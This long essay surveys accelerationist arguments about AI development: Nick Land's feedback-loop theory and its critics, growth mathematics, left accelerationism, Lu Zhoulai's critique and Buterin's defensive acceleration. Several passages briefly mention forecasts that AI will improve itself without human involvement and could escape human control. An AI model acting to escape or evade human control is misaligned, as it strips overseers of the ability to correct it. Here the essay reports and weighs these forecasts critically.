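# Accelerationist Arguments About the Pace and Direction of AI Development

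## What accelerationists claim about AI

Accelerationism is a family of views that people should speed up, steer, or at least not obstruct the joint growth of technology and capitalism. Philosophers and political theorists first developed these views while thinking about capitalism in general. Since 2022 the idea has revived in the technology industry, where a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, wants companies to develop artificial intelligence as fast as possible and with little restriction.

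The pace of AI development is now an ordinary political dispute. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Several heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from the same month, lists at least six factions. Some of them share the accelerationists' forecasts but oppose their conclusions, which is hard to see when accelerationism is treated as a single belief.

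### Where the word comes from

The word appears in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967) as the name of a faction that wants to give ordinary people the technology their rulers keep for themselves. Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, gave the word its present use and meant it as a criticism. Most histories start from his book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), though Monoskop, an online archive of art and theory, lists a blog post of his titled "Accelerationism" from October 2008.

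Noys had in mind a group of French philosophers of the 1970s. Later accelerationists most often quote a passage from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further into it and "accelerate the process". In a definition quoted by the art journal e-flux, Noys called such thinkers "an exotic variant of la politique du pire", the politics of making things worse so that they break. Shaviro (2015), in *Accelerationism Without Accelerationism*, similarly summarizes the position Noys was rejecting as the view that capitalism must become more destructive before it can tear itself apart.

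Other writers then took the insult as a banner, as *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, recounts. Shaviro's own definition, in *No Speed Limit*, is that "the only way out is the way through", and he adds that the word seems to mean something different to each person who uses it. That has only become more true. The theorists Noys criticised hoped to come out on the far side of capitalism. When Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, looked back at what had become of the idea, he found that e/acc "converges with the capitalist marketplace", so the exit has dropped out of the plan. (White supremacists have also used the word since the late 2010s, for violence meant to bring about social collapse, a separate doctrine with no bearing on the arguments about AI.)

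### Four claims

Arguments for speeding up AI usually contain four claims, and their authors often slide from one to the next without marking the step.

- Self-generation: technology increasingly produces the inputs to its own further development, so that it grows with less and less human direction.
- Acceleration: progress is speeding up, which is more than saying that it is fast.
- Inevitability: no government, company or public can stop the process.
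- Desirability: it is good to hasten it.

Self-generation and acceleration are claims about what is happening, so evidence bears on them directly. Inevitability is a forecast about what people will be able to prevent. Desirability is a value judgement, and data on AI progress cannot establish it without a premise about what is worth having.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the debate over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) will transform society. They argue that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about how to read the history of technological change, and that this disagreement is philosophical and partly subjective. They also treat whether AI will be transformative as a question that comes before whether the result would be good. That order seems right, because someone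 who thinks AI will change little has little to hasten or fear.

### Positive feedback

The self-generation claim rests on an idea from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. In a negative feedback loop, a change triggers a response that cancels it. When a room cools, for example, a thermostat switches on the heating until the room is warm again. In a positive feedback loop, the response adds to the change. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the amplifier makes the sound louder and the microphone picks it up again, so the sound grows into a howl within a second or so.

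Nick Land is the British philosopher whose work in the 1990s did most to shape accelerationism. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) describes modern history as a positive feedback loop between commerce and industry, in which machines raise profits and profits pay for more machines. In his words, the loop "grows in order to grow".

For AI the loop is shorter and easier to picture. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described it in *AGI is still 30 years away*, an April 2025 interview with two former AI forecasters, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In his account, AI systems that do software research find ways to run AI more cheaply, so the same stock of chips can run more copies of them, and those copies find further savings. Besiroglu estimated that the cost of running AI at a given level of capability had fallen perhaps a hundredfold from the original GPT-4 to the GPT-4o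 of that time. People made those savings, but their size gives a sense of how much AI systems might find. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that the leading AI companies' "effective workforces" will grow within a year or two from single-digit thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them software.

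Besiroglu accepted Patel's logic that a feedback loop exists, but pointed to two things that weaken the loop. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more effort. AI research also needs experiments, which need chips, and a more capable program does not by itself add any chips.

A positive feedback loop also doesn't have to have a rising growth rate. Savings at a fixed 5% interest rate form a positive feedback loop because the interest earns interest, but the balance grows at a constant rate, doubling about every fourteen years.

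### Exponential growth and acceleration

In everyday speech any steep curve is "accelerating". The accelerationist claim needs a stricter sense, in which the growth rate itself goes up.

A quantity that doubles every 12 months grows to 16 times its original size in four years, and the next four doublings take another four years. This exponential growth is fast, but its doubling time stays the same.

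If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5), the quantity is again 16 times as large, but after 22.5 months. If the halving continued, the remaining doublings would all fit into the next month and a half, because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 24. A smooth curve through these points is 24/(24 − *t*), where *t* is the number of months since the start, and it grows without limit as *t* approaches 24. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the term "technological singularity" comes from that usage.

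Nothing physical grows without limit, so the formula must fail before month 24. The twentieth doubling would have to happen in about one minute. If each doubling involves training a new AI system or running an experiment, that work would have to be finished within the minute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI-driven AI research, makes the more general point that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time needed to complete the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

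The same study describes a middle case that people tend to overlook, in which growth is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity by a fixed date. For example, successive doublings could take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months. The quantity reaches 16 times its starting value after 25 months, only slightly later than in the runaway case. But the sum of the doubling times grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. The first two doublings take the same time in both cases, so an observer could not tell them apart for the first 18 months. By month 24, the runaway case has in theory reached infinity, while the other has not yet reached 16 times its starting value. This matters for the four claims because AI progress can be accelerating without being about to explode.

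Exponential growth is easily confused with acceleration. In the same interview, Patel cited a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. A constant doubling time is exponential growth. It would be acceleration only if the doubling time were getting shorter. The shape of the trend also depends on what one counts, since the same record is a straight line if one counts doublings rather than hours of work.

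When AI progress does accelerate, the cause need not be a feedback loop inside the technology. Besiroglu noted that progress in AI software sped up around the time companies began to scale up computing power much faster, and he suggested that the extra chips may explain a good part of it. Patel doubted that the timing showed cause and effect. But if Besiroglu is right, much of the speed-up came from investment and chip production, and would fade if they stopped.

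### How the claims come apart

Plenty of people hold one or more of the four claims and reject or doubt the rest.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to build its own successors but does not welcome it. The blogger akiranin, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, quotes him as "reluctantly" putting the chance of AI research with no human involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Anthropic takes a similar view in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which associates such AI with both "enormous good" and a higher risk that people lose control of it.

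Erdil and Besiroglu expect acceleration but doubt that it will come from the loop most people credit, in which AI speeds up AI research. They told Patel that "intelligence explosion" is a poor description of what is coming, just as "horsepower explosion" would be an odd name for the Industrial Revolution. In their view, growth will speed up enormously through the automation of the whole economy, with new factories, supply chains and industries as well as better software. Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the same argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Erdil and Besiroglu do not rule out broader feedback loops, and Erdil found robot factories that build more robot factories "much more plausible than a software-only singularity".

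These three also make the most explicit recent case for inevitability. Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not keep from the valley floor. They then argue separately that full automation is desirable. The blogger keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, treats the two claims differently. He calls himself a technodeterminist, someone who thinks that technology largely settles what a society will be like, but he finds almost no argument in their essay that the automated world will be a good one. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, attacks the claim of inevitability and insists that people can still choose which technologies come first.

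Some people also consider faster AI development desirable but not inevitable. The American "tech right", as Texas Public Radio describes it, wants AI research free of regulation because regulation could slow innovation or let China overtake the United States. That concern makes sense only if people can influence the pace. The e/acc movement is inconsistent on this point. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes its manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", while beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, warns that over-regulation slows progress.

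Barnett and colleagues reconcile the claim that full automation is inevitable with the call to hurry by arguing that people cannot avoid automation but can hasten or delay it. Inevitability is then no reason to hurry. The case for haste has to rest on weighing the benefits of having AI sooner, such as earlier medical cures, against the loss of time to prepare.

### The main positions

Land is at one end of the range of accelerationist views. He regards markets and technology as a single self-reinforcing process for which humanity is a "temporary host", and he does not promise that people will benefit. He sees accelerationism less as a programme than as capitalism becoming aware of itself.

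Left accelerationists want to develop capitalism's technology further and take it out of the market's control. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set out this position in a 2013 manifesto, and Land replied that nobody can separate the technology from the capital. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, also aims to steer technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in 2023. He would speed up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation ahead of others.

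A user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Its founders borrow ideas from physics and Nick Land, and they trust competition over central control. Investors such as Marc Andreessen argue for speed on simpler, market grounds, and the tech right also cites the race with China.

The most direct opponents of accelerationists agree with much of their forecast. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expect AI to become far more capable and think it could escape human control. Some of these opponents want a pause or an international treaty. Others, including Amodei, run AI companies and ask for a slower pace.

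The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the forecast instead. They see AI as a "normal technology" that is powerful in the way electricity was and will spread through the economy over decades as firms and institutions learn to use it. They argue that both accelerationists and those who want to slow AI down have misjudged how quickly a new capability in the laboratory changes the world outside it.

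## Nick Land's claim that capitalism and AI build themselves

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. In 1995 he and the philosopher Sadie Plant started a group there called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), which mixed French philosophy with science fiction, rave music and the occult. After leaving Warwick he had a breakdown, moved to Shanghai and later reappeared as a reactionary writer hostile to democracy and equality. D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that Land's vision of AI seemed like fringe raving until technology billionaires and far-right thinkers took it up.

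Land has argued for more than twenty years that capital builds itself, mainly in three texts. "Meltdown" (1994), an essay in the style of a cyberpunk novel, appears in *Fanged Noumena*, a 2011 collection of his work that Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier edited. "Teleoplexy" (2014) is a much drier set of numbered notes. The third is his *Quick-and-Dirty Introduction* of 2017. As Pelotas Rios (2025) points out in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, Land tends to distance himself from the early writing, and he has described it as belonging to "another life". But all three texts describe the same feedback loop, so the argument doesn't depend on the early work alone.

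### What Land took from Marx and from Deleuze and Guattari

*#ACCELERATE#*, an anthology of accelerationist writing edited by Mackay and Avanessian, takes as its starting point the "Fragment on Machines," a passage from Karl Marx's notebooks of the late 1850s. Marx argued that a worker with a hand tool supplies the skill and sets the pace, but that in an automatic system of machines, the knowledge is built into the machinery and the worker becomes a "conscious organ" of it. He expected the growth in productive power from such machinery to eventually destroy capitalism. Land quotes an 1848 speech in which Marx supported free trade because it would hasten the revolution.

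In the 1970s the French theorist Jacques Camatte rejected Marx's prediction that a crisis would free people from capitalism. As Mackay and Avanessian summarize him, Camatte thought that capital had become independent of human will and that productive forces, including workers, now existed only for capital. He concluded that the only response left was to withdraw from that world altogether. Land's diagnosis is close to Camatte's, but Land wants to go further into capitalism instead of withdrawing from it.

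Land took the word "deterritorialization" from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who used it for the way capitalism loosens people and things from fixed places and roles. A peasant tied to a village, for instance, becomes a wage worker who has to sell his labour wherever someone will buy it. Land translates the idea into cybernetics, treating deterritorialization as positive feedback and territorialization as negative feedback. He writes that accelerationism has only ever really been about deterritorialization.

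The translation leaves out part of Deleuze and Guattari's account. Noys (2014) points out in *Malign Velocities* that, for them, every loosening came with a "reterritorialization" that pulled people back into fixed forms such as the family. On this account, capitalism keeps uprooting people and settling them again, so it need not accelerate out of control. Land treats the resettling as something that merely slows the uprooting.

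### The argument in seven steps

Land never lays the argument out in order. Assembled from the three texts, it runs as follows.

1. Saving and machine-building are one process. People divert resources from consumption into better productive equipment, so economics and technology can't be pulled apart.
2. Markets select for productive power. Productive firms become more competitive and their assets more valuable, and investors gain only if they go along with profit maximization.
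3. The gains pay for more productive power, so the circuit drives itself.
4. The circuit has no goal beyond its own growth. Machines began as a means to human ends, and making more of them has become the end.
5. What the circuit selects for is intelligence, which Land groups with efficiency, complexity and "operational capability".
6. Capital will therefore flow into machines that copy and improve themselves, and finally into an intelligence explosion.
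7. Humans are temporary parts. Machines replace them as a way of saving wages, and whatever is still human about capitalism is a sign of its immaturity.

Land coined "teleoplexy" for this kind of process, in which purposes are twisted so that a tool serves itself. In his account, AI is both capitalism's product and its successor. In "Meltdown", he calls man "a problem, drag" for capital to overcome.

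Economists of many schools could accept that firms reinvest and that unproductive firms lose out to competitors. Land's idea that a self-driving circuit must speed up is harder to defend. In "Teleoplexy" he calls acceleration "normal behavior" for such circuits and says that they produce only explosions and traps. But savings at fixed interest, the earlier example of a loop, grow at a constant rate and produce neither. Whether the growth rate rises depends on how much each round of investment adds to the returns on the next, which Land never estimates.

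Land once put dates on the thresholds that history passes on its way to the singularity. "Meltdown" lists them as 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years and each later gap is half the one before, so the series converges on 2012, when no singularity occurred. The series is the runaway curve described earlier, with thresholds in place of doublings. Land doesn't say what happened at each threshold, and five of the ten dates were still in the future when he wrote, so it looks as though he chose the pattern first and calculated the dates from it.

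### Less and less time to decide

Land opens his 2017 introduction by arguing that the time available for making decisions is shrinking, although people assume they will always have as much time to think as before. Institutions can't finish dealing with one change before the next arrives, he says, so events "increasingly just happen", and by the time the public demands that somebody do something, it is too late. He compares this to a hydrogen bomb, in which one explosion crushes the fuel and so sets off a larger one. He thinks the collapse of decision-making and the explosion of technology are likewise parts of a single mechanism.

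This claim is about the ratio between the speed of AI development and the speed of institutions. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a legislature needs two years to pass a law. Capability then quadruples while legislators pass each law. That is a serious problem for the legislature, but the ratio is the same for the tenth law as for the first. Decision time collapses only if the doubling time keeps falling or institutions keep getting slower. Land asserts that institutions are in crisis but measures neither speed.

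Land was also more cautious in 2014. In "Teleoplexy" he predicts that the typical practical problem of modern civilization will be the controlled explosion, which people usually call governance or regulation. He grants that the process might be stopped on some paths, perhaps in the name of a "friendly AI", and that left accelerationists might use a state to disrupt it. Because he allows for these outcomes, his forecast describes a strong tendency, a weaker claim than the "brake failure" of his 2017 text.

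### Hyperstition

Land coined the word "hyperstition" for an idea that makes itself real. Noys describes it as a performative fiction that "creates the future it predicts". In the 1990s Land often wrote as if the future really were causing events in the present. "Meltdown" presents modern history as cover for an invasion from the future, in which the singularity was already assembling itself from the materials of the present.

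In "Teleoplexy", Land writes that capital markets turn science-fiction scenarios into working components of production. The price of a share depends partly on what investors expect the company to earn. A company can therefore raise money today with a persuasive story about future machines, then spend it on the laboratories and equipment that may make the story come true.

That mechanism is real enough, but belief and money can't make every story come true. Investors in the 1990s put money behind many predictions about the internet economy before the dot-com bubble burst in March 2000. A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. One text in *Fanged Noumena* describes the Y2K bug, a fault that left many older computers unable to tell the year 2000 from 1900, as a time bomb that not even martial law could stop. Programmers who took the warnings seriously spent years repairing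 the software, and the general breakdown never came.

Hyperstition also fits awkwardly with the rest of Land's argument. It works through what people believe and choose to fund, and if stories can direct investment towards one future, different stories can direct it elsewhere. That gives people more influence over the loop than he usually allows.

### Autonomy or owners' choices

Directors decide whether to reinvest profits in a new factory, shareholders can ask for dividends instead, and governments can tax the profits. Seen this way, the loop of reinvestment is a long series of human choices, and calling it autonomous leaves out the people who make them.

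Land argues in "Meltdown" that investors benefit from the process only by obeying its rule. An owner who spends the profits on yachts falls behind a rival who spends them on machines. Competition eventually leaves only the second kind of owner, so the argument doesn't require capital to have a mind or a will. Land doesn't deny that the actors and institutions in ordinary histories of capitalism, such as trade, empire and law, exist, but, as Epoch Magazine explains, he increasingly treats them as surface effects of the loop. In "Teleoplexy" he adds that the law's "defective" idea of ownership stops people from noticing how far capital has automated itself.

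This argument shows why a single owner can't leave the race without suffering for it, but not that the race could go on without owners, workers and customers. Similarly, no driver intends a traffic jam or can end one alone, but the jam consists entirely of drivers, and a change in the rules of the road can clear it.

The pressure on owners also depends on how much competition they face. Noys traces Land's picture of the market to the historian Fernand Braudel, who distinguished markets, which were local, face to face and controllable, from capitalism, an "anti-market" of monopolists and speculators. Land keeps the distinction but attributes to markets the vast, opaque power that Braudel saw in monopolies. If Braudel was right, the owners with the most capital face the least competition, so they have the most freedom to decide what happens to their capital.

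The role of states, particularly in China, further complicates Land's claim. Critical Legal Thinking's *Deleuze and the Accelerationsists* quotes a 2010 talk in which Noys argued that accelerationists misunderstand capitalism and end up reproducing its "idealized image". The article agrees with him, arguing that no market functions without laws and constraints. In "Meltdown", Land admired China's special economic zones as places where control from the top was dissolving. Noys instead describes China's boom as state-directed development, and concludes that Land objects to particular kinds of state more than to the state itself.

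Land had a reply to this objection before anyone called him an accelerationist. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, quotes his early book *The Thirst for Annihilation*, where he says that capitalism has never existed "as an achieved system" because political intervention has always held competition back. But this reply weakens his position. If politics has always restrained capitalism, then Land is describing what would happen without that restraint, and people have restrained it for centuries. His theory also becomes hard to disprove, since he can blame any slowdown on interference. Noys compares the CCRU's position with a familiar political complaint, that capitalism disappoints only because the state never let it run freely.

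### Whether profit selects for intelligence

In "Teleoplexy", Land says that teleoplexy is "indistinguishable from intelligence". Without that claim, his argument gives no particular reason to expect the loop to produce AI as well as more capital.

Firms can make money in many ways that involve no gain in intelligence. Noys gives the example of Detroit car plants in the 1970s, where profit rose because people worked harder. Managers spoke of automation, but radical black workers replied that much of this automation was an old-fashioned speed-up of the assembly line under unsafe conditions.

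Land's texts don't agree on what the process selects for. "Meltdown" compares capital to a virus and makes "viral efficiency", or how well something spreads, the final test. But something can spread well without being intelligent. Bacteria, which Land praises in the same essay for their adaptability, are among the most successful organisms on Earth, and they have no brains.

A company that sells the use of an AI model has a direct reason to make the model more capable, which makes this step in Land's argument more plausible for the AI industry now than it was for the economy of 1994. But customers pay for particular services, and a cheap model that does routine work well enough may earn more than a highly capable one.

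Land writes that accelerationism must eventually measure teleoplexy "or disintegrate trying". Prices are the obvious data, but he admits that they are a poor measure. A price reflects relative scarcity, so it doesn't measure what a machine can do in absolute terms. It also includes guesses about the future, which may be wrong. And the markets that set prices are part of the process he wants to measure. He accepts that the research might go against him, so he has at least made a claim that evidence could refute. But he doesn't do the measurement, and without it his equation of capital with intelligence is only a definition.

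### Why anyone should want it

Land calls the process "inherently nihilistic" and doesn't claim that it is good for people. In one of the best-known lines of "Meltdown", he writes that nothing human makes it out of the near future.

When someone asks why anyone should favour such an outcome, Land questions the asker's standpoint. In "Teleoplexy" he argues that anyone who asks what kind of future we want is already speaking for the existing order, which treats its own survival as the purpose of everything else. In "Meltdown" he similarly argues that only someone at least partly insulated from an infection could judge it from above, and he thinks nobody has that insulation from capital.

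If Land is right that there is no outside standpoint from which to judge the process, then nobody can recommend it any more than they can condemn it. People's inability to steer the process also gives them no reason to support it.

Land has a standard of value, though he barely mentions it. He describes the direction of the process as "absolute but obscure improvement", so he must think that more capable systems are better, whoever or whatever they are. Someone might hold that view on reflection, but the fact that markets reward capability does not show that it is right.

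### Brassier on who is left to act

Ray Brassier, who co-edited the collection that brought Land's essays back into circulation, is also one of Land's most careful critics. He made his objection in a 2010 talk at a symposium on accelerationism at Goldsmiths, University of London. The blogger Xenogothic goes through it in *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021).

Land's argument starts from Immanuel Kant's view that the mind shapes all experience, so people never know things as they are in themselves. Land reverses this by arguing that a material process, capitalism, produces people's ideas, and that they can never know this process directly. On his view, what people take for knowledge of the world is a secondary effect of the process. Land's own theory would then also be a product of capitalism, so he needs a reason to think it is true.

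Brassier's central question is "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" Accelerationists tell people to intensify a process that is supposed to do away with beings that can choose and act. Either people's wills still make a difference, in which case capital is less autonomous than Land says, or nobody is left to follow the instruction. Noys makes a more down-to-earth version of this objection, that somebody has to be there to report on the ego's extinction. He adds that a cult of personality grew up around Land while he was announcing that extinction.

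Land's later writing suggests he would accept the second option. In "Teleoplexy" he says that the process carries out the research into itself, and that the accelerationist's own position gets more tangled until it becomes a "terminal identity crisis". In 2017 he called accelerationism the self-awareness of capitalism. On this view the theorist was never the one acting, so nobody needs to be left to act. This removes the paradox but leaves accelerationism as a prediction that offers no advice, and calling oneself an accelerationist then means little more than expecting the prediction to come true.

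Brassier kept Land's use of death to attack the belief that the universe revolves around human beings, as Le explains in a paper comparing the two. But Brassier ties the point to the eventual end of the solar system, which no politics can control, so it gives nobody a reason to speed up the economy.

### Noys on capital's fantasy of producing itself

Noys's main charge is that Land takes a fantasy of capital without labour and presents it as a description. Capital has always depended on people's work, and *Malign Velocities* describes the utopia on capitalism's horizon as pure accumulation "freed from its dependence on the meat of labor". According to Mackay and Avanessian, the integrated machine system also fascinated Marx, even though he had to denounce it as a fantasy of capital.

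Noys also argues that the fantasy convinces people because capitalism constantly pressures them to work faster and buy newer things, which makes the system feel dynamic whether or not its productive powers are growing quickly. He calls the dynamism the accelerationists saw in the 1990s illusory and says they could not grasp the crashes and stagnation that followed.

Land could answer that a fantasy stops being one when engineers build it. If machines can do the work, including the work of making better machines, then capital's dependence on labour was only temporary. Philosophy can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much of the work behind AI still needs people. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on Land's concept of capital, takes a position between the two. It credits him with tracking real tendencies in capitalism, but finds enough contradictions in his philosophy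 to doubt that capital is breaking away from human subjectivity. It also raises the climate crisis as an objection to his vision of a singularity, since an economy that destroys the conditions it depends on would not reach one.

In November 2025 Noys returned to the dispute in a preface to a new edition of his book. The original edition, published in the aftermath of the financial crisis, relied heavily on evidence of a stalled economy. The new preface instead emphasizes large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, which he thinks show how pressing the questions of replacing humans and controlling technology still are. He grants that accelerationists were right to challenge the left's fear of technology, but thinks they mostly replaced it with an equally uncritical love. Following Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim's book *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022), he argues that accelerationists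 and their ecological opponents both think in myths.

Noys also criticises himself for underestimating how much accelerationists owed to Friedrich Nietzsche, who gave them their aggressive tone, their contempt for bourgeois culture and their taste for myth. He admits that his own earlier work relied on a similar appeal to will and choice. He thinks Nietzsche's influence compromises the left accelerationists too, while the right-wing version has proved more durable, including in e/acc, which borrows from Land. William Gibson's cyberpunk novels presented corporations that become sentient as a nightmare, and Noys sees e/acc presenting the same thing as a promise. He objects that once people treat technology as a mythic force to merge with, they stop asking who controls it.

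## Accelerationists who want to choose the direction

Some accelerationists share Land's enthusiasm for technology but don't want markets to decide what people build with it. Left accelerationists would give that decision to public planners, while supporters of d/acc would keep markets but steer them.

### Speed and acceleration in the 2013 manifesto

The political theorists Srnicek and Williams published the *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* a few years after the financial crisis. They thought the left had responded to the crisis badly. Some on the left wanted to bring back the post-war economy of secure factory jobs. Srnicek and Williams thought this was impossible, and also undesirable because the jobs were mind-numbing and went mainly to men. Others on the left had retreated into what they called "folk politics", a reliance on local projects, direct action and leaderless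 groups.

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek credit Nick Land with understanding how capitalism drives technology, but accuse him of confusing speed with acceleration. Suppose a phone company starts releasing a new model every year instead of every two years. Each model must still sell at a profit, so in their terms the company has only gained speed. Acceleration would mean exploring possibilities that the profit requirement rules out, and changing that requirement along the way.

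Srnicek and Williams complain that the only thing developing is "marginally better consumer gadgetry", and that capitalism has begun to hold technology back or at least to direct it toward needlessly narrow ends. They do not claim that technical progress is speeding up, and what they mean by acceleration is unrelated to growth rates. AI capability could double every month without accelerating in their sense if companies used all of it to sell more advertising.

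The first complaint is less convincing now, because profit-seeking companies have paid for much of the recent progress in AI, which goes well beyond better gadgets. The second complaint is about what technology is for, so rapid progress doesn't answer it. Srnicek and Williams's best evidence is working time. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would eventually work about three hours a day. Productivity has risen greatly since then, but full-time employees still work more than twice that. Employers may have taken the gains, or people may have preferred more goods to more free time. Srnicek and Williams assume the first explanation without arguing against the second.

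### The programme, and who would carry it out

Srnicek and Williams want to take over capitalism's factories, logistics and computer networks and put them to common use. They see the existing infrastructure as a springboard, not something to smash. Planners would need economic models and large amounts of data, so the left would have to learn to work with both. One precedent they cite is Project Cybersyn, a system that Salvador Allende's government in Chile built in the early 1970s to manage state-owned industry with telex machines and a central computer. The project ended when the army overthrew Allende in 1973. They also cite Soviet experiments with cybernetics and mathematical planning, and blame both failures on the political and technical limits of the time.

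The best-known part of the left-accelerationist programme is now basic income, which Srnicek and Williams added after the manifesto, in their book *Inventing the Future* (2015). The book demands full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and an end to the belief that people must earn their living through work. The demands are meant to support one another. People with a guaranteed income can turn down bad jobs, so employers have to pay more for that work, which gives them a reason to automate it. A shorter week then spreads the remaining work among more people.

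The strength of Land's retort to this plan depends on what he means by capital. If capital is any process that diverts resources from consumption into better machines, then a planned economy has capital too, and he is right by definition. If he means private owners competing for profit, he has to explain the space programmes of the mid-twentieth century, which governments directed and paid for. Srnicek and Williams cite these programmes as a promise that capitalism failed to keep. The programmes show that not every goal has to be chosen for profit. They are much weaker evidence that planners could run a whole economy and keep it inventive, and the two planning experiments that Srnicek and Williams cite don't strengthen that case.

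A more damaging objection is that nobody is in a position to carry out the programme. Marx expected the industrial working class to do it. Srnicek and Williams deny that a ready-made global working class exists, and they call organised labour "relatively impotent" and left-wing parties hollowed out. They decline to name an organisation that could do this and instead call for an "ecology of organisations" with three medium-term goals: new intellectual institutions, more popular control of the media, and an alliance of people in insecure work. They hope that progress on each goal will make the others easier, but all three need money or power to begin with, and they ask for funding from governments, think tanks, unions or rich individuals.

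Their model for the first goal is the Mont Pelerin Society, a club of free-market intellectuals founded in 1947. They date the dominance of free-market politics from 1979, so by their own account the method took about three decades, with support from business interests. Full automation makes the problem harder, because workers can win concessions by striking only while employers need them. If full automation comes before a basic income, the people who were supposed to demand that income will have lost their main means of pressure.

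### Lu Zhoulai on acceleration under the market

In *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点* (roughly, "AI acceleration may become capitalism's perfect detonation point"), the Chinese professor Lu Zhoulai (2026) argues that the American right took over the left's accelerationism from 2018 onwards. In his account, right-wing accelerationists hoped that automation, computing power and data would lift capitalism out of slow growth, but they are deepening the crisis they wanted to escape.

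Lu starts from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which new technologies renew capitalism by destroying old industries. Steam, railways and electricity each brought speculation and inequality at first. A crisis then forced governments and firms to change their institutions, after which jobs and wages grew. He sees two reasons why AI may break this pattern. Railways and electricity took decades to build, which left time for political struggle and reform, whereas a few American companies gained control of the leading AI models, chips and data within years. Labour's share of income also keeps shrinking, so the broad gains that followed earlier technological revolutions may never come.

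Lu calls the result "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the ordinary economy. Companies produce more while the workers they have replaced buy less. Lu claims that each new AI job in the United States eliminates dozens of older ones and pays a fraction of what they did, but he cites no source for either figure. The mechanism is also incomplete, because owners can spend their profits on data centres and power stations. Total demand therefore need not fall when wages do, and the economy could be very unequal without collapsing.

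Lu's point about time is stronger, because it doesn't require a collapse. If a few firms secure control of essential infrastructure before legislators have agreed on any rules, later reformers will have to overcome entrenched owners. Lu also dismisses basic income as a socialism of distribution without production, in which technology companies keep the machines and everyone else gets an allowance. He aims this criticism at the right, but it applies equally to *Inventing the Future*. People who depend on payments from the machines' owners have little security if the owners stop wanting to pay.

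Lu reads the manifesto less fairly, as a plan to sharpen capitalism's contradictions until the system breaks, and so concludes that the right is unintentionally doing the left's work. But Srnicek and Williams never treat perpetual crisis as the way to achieve their programme. They present it as the alternative.

Lu proposes the state as the missing agent. He contrasts the American model with China's, in which he says national strategy guides AI and the government has more tools outside the market for handling AI's risks. But a government that directs the chips, models and data holds the same concentrated power that alarms him when a few companies hold it.

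### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin fears both kinds of concentration of power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he notes that OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and worries that similar technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, but an army of robots would remove that check.

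He is otherwise enthusiastic about technology and uneasy about slowing it down. He points out that on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, both world wars are dips in a long rise. But he denies that maximizing profit is enough to steer technology in the right direction. His examples are environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to fund the research. But these successes came after the damage had become visible, so they offer little reassurance about a technology whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

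Buterin therefore proposes speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. The "d" in "d/acc" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential". He argues that when attack is easy, people look for a strong protector, who may then stay in charge for good, and that good defences make the protector less necessary. His examples come from geography. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, which helped it survive as a country where local governments hold much of the power. Free institutions fared badly on the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy.

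His list of defences includes supplies that can survive the breakdown of international trade, secure operating systems, and tools for spotting scams. Each is meant to protect people without giving anyone new powers over them. With better vaccines and cleaner indoor air, for instance, governments would have less reason to order people to stay at home.

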